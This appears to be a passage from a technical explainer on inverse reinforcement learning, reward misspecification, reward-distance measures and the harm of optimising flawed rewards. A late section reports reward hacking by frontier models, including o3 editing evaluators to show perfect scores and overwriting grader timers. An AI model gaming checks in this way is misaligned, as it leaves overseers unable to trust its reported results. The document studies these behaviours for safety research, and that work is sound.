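Strong log-concavity requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against any one of the reward weights, to bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. The curve can therefore have only one peak, so once an action starts to become less likely as the weight increases, further increases can't make it more likely again. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding won't lead that person to switch to vanilla.

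With unlimited recordings, the bound has a short proof:

1. Under the model, the true reward explains the behaviour less well than a perfect description would. The shortfall in average log probability is the KL divergence.
2. The learner's estimate explains the behaviour at least as well as the true reward does, but no better than a perfect description. Its advantage over the true reward is therefore at most the KL divergence.
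3. Because of the curvature, a reward at a distance d from the learner's estimate explains the behaviour worse by at least (c/2)d². So (c/2)d² is at most the KL divergence.

Suppose the learner assumes that the courier is Boltzmann-rational with β = 4.6, so that a courier who values the right door at 1 unit would choose the wrong one 1% of the time. Badly printed labels raise the actual error rate to 2%. The KL divergence between the courier's actual and assumed behavior is about 0.004, and the learner infers that the courier values the right door at 0.85 units instead of 1. If the learner considers values from 0 to 1, c is about 0.21 and the theorem limits the error to 0.19, so the estimate couldn't have been below 0.81.

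The bound is much weaker for rare events, because c depends on how often the rarer action happens under the most extreme reward the learner considers. If a disaster might lower the reward by 1,000,000 units, a Boltzmann-rational courier would practically never cause one, so c is so close to 0 that the bound is useless. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the learner wrongly inferring that the courier's disasters lower the reward by 4 units, even though the KL divergence is then only about 0.05 per decision.

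The condition can also fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3×3 grid with a reward parameter between 0 and 10. Going up from the centre is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could have either a low or a high parameter, and a slight error in the model could move the estimate from one range to the other. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

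### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues also limit the KL divergence that two common biases can cause. If a short-sighted person has a discount factor of γ₁ and the model assumes γ₂, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₂ − γ₁| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

A similar formula covers false beliefs about what actions do. Both limits fall to 0 as the bias disappears, but they can be very high. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the limit is 500. That is far too high to be useful, so the claim that errors are small in practice depends on the experiments.

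The first experiments used three 8×4 grids. A simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3, at the risk of getting trapped in lava, or settle for a closer stopping point worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner was given everything except the value of the distant goal, which it chose from 64 values between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray and were too keen on the distant goal. Others were short-sighted and too quick to settle for the closer stopping point. Under both biases, small KL divergences came with small reward errors, and the reward error rose less than proportionally as the divergence grew.

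The same pattern appeared in the video game Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from 10,000 recorded observations. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways or hadn't finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 real people playing a version of the game. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained an imitator on these flights and used it as the demonstrator. They started with a model of a near-optimal pilot and mixed in increasing proportions of the imitator's behaviour. The inferred position became more accurate as the model came closer to the imitator's behaviour, and no small modelling error produced a very inaccurate estimate.

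These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The learner had to infer only one unknown number in each experiment. Mixing in the demonstrator's own policy also improves the model in every respect at once, whereas a developer may correct one bias and leave in place another that the first had been offsetting. Hong and colleagues' theorem shows that, under their assumptions, a better model of the person lowers the upper limit on the error in the learned reward. The error itself can still rise as long as it stays below that limit, so the theorem doesn't establish their claim that a better model will steadily improve the learned reward.

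### Which mistakes leave the best policy unchanged

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) first asked when a learner with a wrong behavioural model and unlimited data still finds a reward with exactly the right best policies, or exactly the right ranking of all policies. They did not yet measure errors.

The Boltzmann model does well on the easier of these tests. It recovers the right best policies from anyone who gives every action some probability and always makes the best action the most probable, even if their mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. A courier who delivers to the right door 99% of the time meets this condition whether the other 1% comes from tiredness, bad light or smudged labels. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no misspecification. The Boltzmann result is good support for the claim that inference tolerates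 ordinary slips, but it applies only to the environment where the recordings were made.

The full ranking of policies is harder to recover, and the Boltzmann model gets it right only if the sole error is in β. If the learner assumes a β half as large as the real one, it judges every mistake to be twice as harmful as it is, which doesn't change how policies rank. But if the courier takes more care near a school than elsewhere, even when the stakes are the same, one value of β can't describe both places, and the learner will overestimate the harm of mistakes near the school. It will still find the best policy for the recorded round, but it may rank other policies wrongly. According to AIhub, the full ranking may matter more where nobody can compute an optimal policy, as in most complex environments.

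None of the standard models passes either test if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how actions change the situation. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct values of either would still give similar best policies, but left the question for later. To answer it, they needed a way to measure how wrong a reward is.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

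The straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers is a misleading measure of how much the rewards differ, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Hong and colleagues use the square of this distance. Suppose one courier gains a millionth of a unit from using the right door, and another loses a millionth. Their rewards are almost identical but rank all policies in opposite orders.

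Skalse and Abate use the *STARC distance* instead, which they and four other researchers introduced in 2023. It takes three steps:

1. For each reward, consider every version that differs only by potential shaping or by how it divides an action's average reward among the possible outcomes. Choose the version whose numbers have the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide that version by the square root of its sum of squares, so that the size of the reward no longer matters.
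3. Take the straight-line distance between the two results and halve it.

A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are √2/2, or about 0.71, apart. The distance also gives upper and lower limits on the worst-case regret from using one reward in place of the other.

A learned reward can lead to terrible choices even when its STARC distance from the true reward is small. Suppose that, for a single decision, the true penalties for the right action, an ordinary mistake and a disaster are 0, 1 and 1,000,000, but the learner infers 0, 1 and 4. The STARC distance is only about 0.12, yet a system using the learned reward would accept a 24% chance of disaster to avoid an ordinary mistake that was otherwise certain.

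### Small errors with no guarantee

Skalse and Abate say that a behavioural model f is *ε-robust* to another model g if four conditions hold:

- If people behave according to g and the learner assumes f, every reward that fits the behaviour is within ε of the true reward.
- The same is true if people really do behave according to f.
- f can account for every policy that g can produce.
- f and g are different.

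The first condition is demanding because it covers *every* reward that fits, so Skalse and Abate don't assume that the learner will choose a sensible one. They use this definition to prove results about three kinds of small error.

A model tolerates small changes in behaviour only if very different rewards always produce noticeably different policies. No continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, does this for every reward. For example, someone with a tiny preference for the right door behaves almost exactly like someone with a tiny preference for the wrong one, but their rewards are at a STARC distance of 1. Requiring the numbers in the reward to be large doesn't help, because potential shaping can make them large without making the person care more.

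This theorem seems less worrying than it sounds, because getting a person's very weak preference backwards does them very little harm. The STARC distance doesn't reflect this because it ignores the size of preferences. The theorem also stops applying to the Boltzmann model if the learner assumes that the strength of people's preferences, after the first STARC step, lies between some minimum and some maximum. The model then tolerates sufficiently small changes, although these may have to be minute if the learner must allow for disasters.

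**A slightly wrong discount factor.** Suppose the courier can drive straight to a customer or stop at a parcel locker on the way. An altered reward adds 990 units to the true reward for arriving at the locker and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later penalty counts as 990 and cancels the bonus, so behaviour stays the same and a learner that assumes 0.99 can't tell the two rewards apart. If the courier's factor is actually 0.98, the penalty counts as only 980, and the altered reward overvalues the stop by 10 units. With changes 100 times as large, the error would be 1,000 units. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor.

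Suppose the learner is slightly wrong about the world. It thinks a short cut is clear 50% of the time, but the true figure is 51%. One reward gives 0 whatever happens. Another gives +10,000 if the short cut is clear and −10,000 if it is blocked. Both average 0 at 50%, but at 51% the second averages 200. Here too, Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible, however small the error.

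### Why the two groups disagree

The clearest conflict is over the discount factor. Hong and colleagues give an upper bound on the reward error that falls to 0 as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, while Skalse and Abate say that no useful guarantee exists unless the two are exactly equal. Both results can be correct because they make different assumptions.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
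|---|---|---|
| Rewards the learner considers | A family in which only one reward fits best | All possible rewards, unless stated otherwise |
| Measure of reward error | Squared distance between parameters | STARC distance |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over sets of recordings, for the true reward | Every true reward and every reward that fits |
| Condition on behaviour | Strong log-concavity | None of this kind |

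The first row explains most of the conflict over discounting. In the grid experiments, the only unknown was the value of the goal, so the learner couldn't add a bonus for entering one square and a penalty for leaving it. The locker and shortcut examples need a learner that can choose among such rewards.

Skalse and Abate object that, in practice, demonstrations rarely determine a single reward. They also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition and say that Hong and colleagues don't show whether it typically holds. Hong and colleagues claim that many natural biases satisfy it in their experiments, but the experiments they report compare reward error with KL divergence, which is only indirect evidence that the condition holds.

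Skalse and Abate accept that considering fewer rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still included. They are also less pessimistic when the true reward is probably simple and the learner prefers simple rewards, because the behavioural model then only has to be robust among simple rewards. Such a learner would be unlikely to infer a bonus of 990 units at a parcel locker.

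The assumptions of Hong and colleagues are closer to the truth for a courier's ordinary deliveries, since developers can list the few things that matter and estimate their weights. The warnings of Skalse and Abate are more relevant to a large neural network that can represent almost any reward and will operate in unfamiliar conditions. Skalse and Abate recommend that developers examine learned rewards carefully and combine demonstrations with other kinds of data.

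### Misjudging what a person knew or could do

A learner can be right about a person's biases and still misunderstand their situation. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans discuss mistakes a learner can make about the person's options, information, and long-term plans.

A courier might avoid a tunnel because the van is too tall for it. A learner that thinks the courier could have used the tunnel may conclude that the courier dislikes tunnels. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that errors about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic. A learner can also be wrong about what the person knew. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew would infer that they wanted a walk instead of a drink. More recordings wouldn't correct the mistake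 if the learner made the same assumption each time.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a learner watching Alice, who had nine days to finish a tedious task and left it until the last day. One version of the learner assumed that she planned rationally apart from random errors. After six days, it was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort it took. When she finally did the work, its estimate rose to only a little above where it had started. Another version allowed that Alice might give extra weight to immediate comfort, and it never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

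Long-term plans can make a wrong explanation predict behavior better than the right one. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy the job will be right on 99 of the 100 days. If it gives boring work a probability of 99% each day, leaving 1% for the action on day 100, it gives the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. A model with the right goal but uncertain details might give each day's action 94%, and so give the record a probability of 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021. The wrong explanation would then fit the record better, but it would predict that the person will keep doing the boring job after a shortcut to the goal appears.

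A model can predict someone's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of conditions, but he may smoke only because he is addicted. Steinhardt and Evans mention proposals to give more weight to choices that people make after long reflection, but nobody has turned these into a practical and safe method.

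### People who act in order to teach

A person who knows that a machine is learning from them may start teaching it instead of doing the task as usual. Suppose a courier can reach a door by a path or across a lawn, and the customer allows walking on the lawn. A courier who is just working uses each route half the time, but one who is teaching always crosses the lawn to show that it is allowed.

Now the learner sees the courier take the path. If it began with no opinion and assumes that the courier is only working, it assigns a probability of 2/3 to the lawn being forbidden. If it assumes that the courier is teaching, it becomes certain, which is unjustified if the courier was only working.

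Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer. They call people *literal* if they simply do the task and *pedagogic* if they teach, and give learners the same names according to what they assume. They prove this ranking for any task where the person and the learner share the same payoff:

1. A pedagogic learner does at least as well with a pedagogic person as a literal learner does, because it responds in the best possible way to that person.
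2. A literal learner does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the teaching is meant to help it.
3. With a literal person, a literal learner does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because its assumption is correct.

Interpreting a teacher literally is therefore never worse than treating ordinary work as teaching. But the proof also shows that the pedagogic learner does better when the person is teaching in the way the learner assumes.

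Milli and Dragan tested this on demonstrations by 60 people recruited online. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others also earned money for the points of a learner who would see their demonstration. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles.

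As the theory predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic learner even with people who were teaching, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic model came from cognitive science, and researchers had already fitted it to human demonstrations.

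One reason is that people don't all teach the same way. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. But that drop was too small to explain the result with real people, who must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

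Giving the pedagogic learner a more accurate model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan explain why with a small example that compares two models of how people with two possible goals behave. The better predictor assigns nine recorded choices four times the probability that the worse one does. But when the learner infers the goals from those choices, it assigns the correct set of nine goals a probability of only 12.5% using the better predictor, compared with 14.8% using the worse one. The worse predictor exaggerates a difference between people with one goal and people with the other, which happens to make an ambiguous choice more informative.

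A depot that pays couriers to deliver test parcels to known addresses could therefore hide the addresses from the learner and see which model recovers them most often, as well as checking how well its model predicts the couriers' mistakes. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly for this accuracy, though they note that the optimisation is much harder. They also suggest making learners simpler, so that people can predict what a learner will infer and teach it more easily.

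## How much harm can come from optimising a slightly wrong reward

A learned reward will always be somewhat wrong, however carefully developers model the demonstrator's mistakes. The harm depends on how large the errors are and which situations they affect, because an optimiser may steer towards the situations that the learned reward overrates.

### When the error is small everywhere

Suppose the learned reward is within e of the true reward at every decision, whatever the situation, action and outcome. Over a day of T decisions, any policy's learned return is then within Te of its true return. This limits the regret in three steps:

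1. The best policy's learned return is at most Te below its true return.
2. The optimiser's policy has a learned return at least as high as that, because the optimiser chose it for its learned return.
3. The true return of the optimiser's policy is at most Te below its learned return.

The regret is therefore at most 2Te. With e = 0.01, that is 2 units a day, the same as the human courier's regret. For example, suppose that one route is really worth 1.9 units a day more than another. If the learned reward is 0.01 too low at every decision on the better route and 0.01 too high at every decision on the worse one, the worse route scores 0.1 higher. The system then chooses it and loses 1.9 units a day, and even a more powerful optimiser can't lose more than 2.

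This bound is weak because it depends on the largest error anywhere. IRL can estimate the harm of a disaster at about 4 units when it is really 1,000,000, because it infers the harm from how rarely disasters happen. Then e is 999,996 and the limit is about 200 million units a day, twice the 100 million that a disaster at every decision would cause.

### When the error is small on average

Developers can rarely check a learned reward everywhere, but they may be able to estimate its average error, e, over the courier's recorded decisions. Errors about rare disasters barely affect e. For example, an error of 999,996 units at 1 decision in 100 million adds only about 0.01 units to it.

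A new policy may reach the badly scored situations much more often than the courier did. The *coverage ratio*, C, is the largest factor by which the new policy makes any situation more frequent. Let x be a single decision together with its outcome. P(x) is its share of the courier's decisions, and Q(x) its share of the new policy's decisions. By definition, Q(x) is at most C × P(x). If R̂ is the learned reward and R the true one, the gap between the new policy's learned and true returns is at most

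T Σ Q(x)|R̂(x) − R(x)| ≤ T Σ C P(x)|R̂(x) − R(x)| = CTe.

For the courier's own policy, C is 1 and the limit is 1 unit a day. The actual error equals this limit, since the learned reward for an average day is −1 unit instead of −2.

Now suppose that both rewards also count time, and that a shortcut through a crowded square saves 5 units a day but always kills someone. Under the learned reward the shortcut scores 5 − 4 = +1, so the optimiser takes it every day. The true result is 5 − 1,000,000, a loss of nearly a million units. Disasters now make up 1 in 100 of the van's decisions, compared with 1 in 100 million of the courier's, so C is a million. The bound is 1,000,000 × 100 × 0.01 = 1,000,000 units, and the actual gap between the learned and true scores is 999,996. The other situations on the shortcut add nothing to the gap, because both rewards give them the same value.

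In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proved a similar bound for endless runs with a discount factor γ. Regret is at most 2Ce/(1 − γ), where 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of T. The factor of 2 appears because the learned reward may underrate the best policy as well as overrate the chosen one. They also calculate the coverage ratio separately for each decision, so if the disaster always came at the same point in the day, C would be 100 million and the limit would be 100 times looser.

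In practice the developers would probably not even measure the average error of 0.01, because the recordings would almost certainly contain no disaster and the two rewards would then agree on every recorded decision. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a test set can only show that a learned reward is accurate on that kind of data, whereas optimising the reward necessarily changes the data.

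### Scoring events that haven't happened

A more sensitive measure of error doesn't solve the problem if the data stay the same. Gleave and colleagues propose the *EPIC distance*, which removes the effects of potential shaping and measures how strongly two rewards correlate over a chosen set of examples. If we treat each decision separately and use the courier's true frequencies, the EPIC distance between the true and learned rewards is about 0.71, as large as for two unrelated rewards. But the distance drops to 0 if the examples contain no disasters.

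The remedy is to choose better examples. Gleave and colleagues advise covering every realistic situation, and they used random actions for this in their experiments. Random actions would be unsafe for a delivery van, but a reward function can score an event that has never occurred, so people can describe a collision and say how bad it would be. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the scored examples is an imagined collision. The shortcut's coverage ratio is then only 10, and an average error of 0.01 limits the gap to 10 × 100 × 0.01 = 10 units a day. Achieving that average would be hard, because the learner would have to score a collision accurately to within 10 units in a million, but a larger error would now show up in the test.

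This works only for disasters that someone has thought of. For all the others the coverage ratio stays as high as before, and no clever training method can remove its effect in general. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learning method there is some true reward that forces a regret of the order of

√(Cε) + M√(C ln K / N),

where ε measures how badly even the best of K candidate rewards fits the true one, M is the largest possible reward, and N is the number of examples. More data shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. This is a worst case, and a typical true reward may be kinder.

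In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), researchers trained a network to reproduce a known reward, using an expert's recorded moves in a grid world. The network's output closely matched the true reward on those moves, but the network had learned a different rule. In a new version of the grid, with an object that destroys the goal, a system optimising the learned reward would go to that object and earn no true reward.

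A reward can even fail in the environment where the system learned it. Researchers often train a reward and a policy together, so people keep correcting the reward in the situations that this policy reaches. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested finished rewards by training new policies on them from scratch. In some experiments the new policy failed, and how badly it failed depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of runs in its training data. A new policy begins by behaving differently from the old one, so it can reach situations where the reward is wrong and nobody had a reason to correct it.

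### Matching the demonstrator's averages

A system can sometimes match the courier's return without learning the reward accurately. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the numbers of misdelivered parcels and collisions. A policy's return is then the same weighted sum of the features' average daily totals. If the system and the courier have the same averages, they have the same return, whatever the weights are.

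Abbeel and Ng's guarantee rests on this fact. Let μ(π) be the list of average totals under policy π, and w the list of true weights. The difference in return between the system and the courier is

|w · μ(system) − w · μ(courier)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(system) − μ(courier)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers. They scale the weights so that ‖w‖ is at most 1. A system whose averages are within a distance d of the courier's then earns a return within d of the courier's.

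The learned weights are used only to find the remaining differences between the expert's behaviour and the system's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the learned reward as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far. If one of those policies used the shortcut, it would cause a collision every day, while the recordings would show none. The next set of weights would penalise collisions, and the optimiser would move away from the shortcut. The system does not need to learn whether the penalty for a collision should be 4 units or 1,000,000.

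How bad a collision is still affects how close the match has to be. If the system stops learning when each average is within 0.01 of the courier's, it may cause a collision once in 100 days, the same rate that a total variation distance of 0.01 allows. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the collision measure was 0.0000 for the careful driver and 0.0001 for the policy that learned from it. This is an excellent match by their standard, but the learned policy had some recorded collisions while the careful driver had none.

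The number of recordings that Abbeel and Ng's theorem asks for is

m ≥ 2k / (d(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. If we use the courier's T = 100 in place of 1/(1 − γ), with two features and a δ of 0.01, about 240,000 recorded days are enough to keep the extra cost within 1 unit when ‖w‖ is 1. If a collision costs 1,000,000 units, the formula asks for a trillion times as many. It gives a number that is always sufficient, and fewer recordings may well do.

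Leaving out a feature does more damage. Abbeel and Ng show that the guarantee then weakens in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features can't express. If this part is at most r per decision, it can change each policy's return by up to Tr, which adds up to 2Tr to the possible shortfall. A missing feature that never changes the reward by more than 0.01 units per decision adds at most 2 units a day. If the missing feature is collisions, r is 1,000,000 and the bound is too large to be useful.

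Matching averages without that feature need not even produce days like the courier's. Abbeel and Ng's final policy can be a mixture that picks one of several policies at random at the start of each run. If the features record only how many parcels arrive and when the van gets back, the system could match the courier's averages exactly by driving on the pavement and finishing two hours early on half the days, and finishing two hours late on the other half. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a designer examine the policies by hand and choose an acceptable one, and they show that at most k + 1 policies need examining. A designer who watched the van on a fast day would see it driving on the pavement.

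### Testing a policy against many possible rewards

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't rely on a single learned reward. They estimate how badly a policy could do under the rewards that remain plausible after the demonstrations:

1. Draw many rewards at random, choosing each in proportion to its probability given the demonstrations. This step uses the Boltzmann model and scales every reward so that the sizes of its weights add up to 1.
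2. For each reward, calculate how much return the policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward, rather than with the demonstrator.
3. Sort the losses and find the one that only 5% of plausible rewards exceed. In finance, this is the 95% *value at risk*.
4. Move a little further up the list to allow for the limited sample. With 1,000 rewards, the 961st smallest loss gives 95% confidence.

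In 200 random grid worlds, Brown and Niekum's method used a single demonstration to set a limit on the loss that an older guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to match. The true loss was within the new limit about 98% of the time. However, the new limit leaves out the least plausible rewards, whereas the older guarantee holds for any weights on the features.

They also ranked three policies for a simulated car after one demonstration of safe driving. One policy avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, another stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. Ranking by a simple worst-case limit, which depended only on the feature whose average differed most from the demonstrator's, put the safe policy last. The demonstrator had used all three lanes, so the safe policy's preference for one lane counted as a bigger difference than the other policies'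 collisions. Ranking by value at risk gave the right order, because the demonstrator's individual choices made it unlikely that lanes mattered more than crashes.

The method must assume how reliably the demonstrator acts before it can calculate a limit on the loss, and a wrong assumption can make that limit wrong. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time but the learner assumed near-perfect behaviour, the limit was often below the true loss.

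The 5% of rewards left out can also include one under which the policy is disastrous. Suppose that after seeing the recordings, the learner assigns a 97% probability to a reward that deducts 4 units for a fatal collision and 3% to one that deducts 1,000,000. This example leaves out the scaling in the first step to keep the numbers simple. The shortcut is the best policy under the first reward, so its loss there is 0, and so is its 95% value at risk. Its average loss is about 30,000 units a day. Brown and Niekum mention another measure, *conditional value at risk*, which averages the losses in the worst 5% of cases. For the shortcut, this would be about 600,000 units, enough for anyone to reject the policy.

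The same calculation can help a system choose a safer policy. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, a demonstration shows that red squares are worse than white ones but not how much worse. The most likely reward makes red only slightly worse, so the best policy for it crosses some red squares. A policy that reduces the 99% value at risk goes round them. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the bound to request the further demonstrations that should reduce the possible loss most. Sampling rewards was slow at first because the learner had to solve the task again for each one. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) reports that newer methods take minutes on tasks with visual input, where earlier ones would have taken days. It also reports that a system can now determine with high confidence when it has seen enough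 demonstrations of a particular task.

### When the reward omits something people value

So far, a missing feature has mattered because the system could no longer match the courier on that feature. An optimiser with no demonstrations to match can do worse, because it may increase its reward by sacrificing whatever the reward omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this happens.

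In their model, the world has L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The system receives a *proxy*, an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could score higher by lowering that attribute further and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

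Suppose a depot values speed, x, and care, y. The van has limited time and attention, so x + y can't exceed 10. Care can be negative, for instance if the van runs red lights. Let the utility be

U = 2 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y).

Extra speed matters less and less, while each further loss of care does more harm than the last. If the van starts with a speed of 2 and care of 8, U is about 1.7. An objective that mentions only speed helps at first, and U reaches its maximum of 1.9 when both are 5. After that it falls, and where it ends depends on the floor:

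| Lowest possible care | Final speed | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| −10 | 20 | −1,022 |
| −20 | 30 | −1,048,574 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show the same rise and fall in a model of a website that recommends content. People valued advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but the system optimised only two of these. Whichever two it optimised, total utility rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level.

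Their main theorem shows when optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring utility down to any chosen level or below, as long as the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. This happens exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of possible states better than that level is *compact*. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. The condition is met if the benefit of each attribute per unit of resources spent shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, total benefit and total resource use are sums over the separate attributes, and the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never approach zero.

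The theorem doesn't apply to every trade-off. If the depot's utility were x + y, each unit of care lost would be replaced by a unit of speed worth the same amount, so the van could keep trading care for speed without making the depot worse off. The harm is also unlimited only in the sense that a lower floor allows more of it. In any particular world, the floor is fixed and the harm is limited. If the floor is 0, the depot in the example loses less than one unit.

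Omitting an attribute is also very different from giving it too little weight. Suppose the objective includes both speed and care but counts each loss of care at 4 millionths of its true value, the same proportion by which IRL undervalued the courier's disasters. The van stops when care reaches about −4, and utility is then about −14. This is poor, but far better than the −1,048,574 that results from omitting care, because the harm from losing care grows so fast that even a tiny weight eventually stops the optimiser. Nothing similar prevents the fatal shortcut, because the harm from a collision is fixed and the learned reward counts it as less than the value of the time saved.

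Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse several remedies, which need progressively more from the system or its users:

- **Leave everything else alone.** If the system keeps every omitted attribute at its present value, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. The difficulty is that the system has to protect attributes nobody told it about.
- **Update the objective regularly.** People watch the results, then change the objective or switch the system off. This guarantees nothing if the system may destroy a lot of care for a tiny gain in speed, so the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when the freed resources go to the objective. If people always include the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, small steps are sure to improve matters.
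- **Do both.** At each step, people include the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the system holds all the others constant. Under the assumptions of both other remedies, this leads to the best possible state.

For the depot, updating the objective would mean asking for speed until both attributes reach 5, then stopping. The reviews have to be frequent compared with how fast the system works. If the van gained 20 units of speed between the first two reviews, care would already be at −12 and utility at about −4,094. The system also must not interfere with people's ability to change its objective.

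These remedies assume that people can see the state of the world and know what they care about most in it. That is reasonable for late parcels but much less so for the daily chance of a fatal collision, which could rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 without anyone at the depot noticing for years.

### Models that scored well without doing the task

*Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in a reward or test to score well without achieving its purpose. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents many cases. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and it had given OpenAI's o3 a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, each with an automatic score. METR counted the runs in which o3 cheated:

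| RE-Bench task | Runs | Runs with reward hacking | How o3 cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 | 21 | Calculated the answer in advance and stored it, so that the program looked very fast |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 28 | 12 | Changed the evaluator to give a perfect score, or looked for leaked solutions |
| Optimize a Kernel | 24 | 6 | Overwrote the grader's timer or copied the grader's answer |
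| All RE-Bench tasks | 128 | 39 | |

In one of the Rust runs, o3's program gave the same kind of minimal answer to every problem and altered the evaluation so that each answer passed and the reported accuracy was always 100%.

Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another set of METR's tasks. METR thinks this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea of doing so. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible. METR saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

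The flaws in those cases were in tests that people had written, but learned rewards have flaws too. Developers of language models often train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, and then optimise the language model for high scores. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the pairs. On one kind of exploit, called hedge stripping, one model scored the good answer higher only 21.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Larger models weren't consistently better. If optimisation found such an exploit, it would favour using it in every answer, just as the van takes the shortcut every day.

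*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) later found large differences in how often language models cheat when they use tools to complete tasks that offer opportunities to do so. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of the tasks with no recorded exploits, so cheating wasn't necessary for a high score. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used an exploit 13.9% of the time and sometimes tried to change a task's constraints, especially in harder versions.

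*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, compares that 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that optimising for a reward made exploits more common, but it comes from one family of models on one benchmark. The survey advises against combining rates from different tests. It also recommends that reports state whether the model could inspect the scoring code, and whether it still cheats after developers close the loophole.

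*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in 21 text games, which avoids arguments about what counts as cheating. Models varied widely in how often they cheated, and a model's rate with one kind of loophole didn't predict its rate with another. Rates differed even between loopholes of the same kind, partly because some were easier to find. A model that doesn't use a hard-to-find loophole may therefore still use an obvious one, or use the hard one once it gets better at searching.

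## Optimising while staying close to human behaviour

An optimiser that follows the courier's learned reward takes the fatal shortcut every day, although the courier takes it perhaps once in a million days. Developers can reduce this risk without correcting every error in the reward, by limiting how far the system's behaviour moves from a trusted *base policy*, usually a person or an imitation of one. The system can then do better than the courier while its risk of disaster stays linked to the courier's. How much extra risk the limit allows depends on how the developers measure the distance, and common measures with ordinary-looking settings differ in this by a factor of nearly a thousand.

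### Picking from the courier's best days

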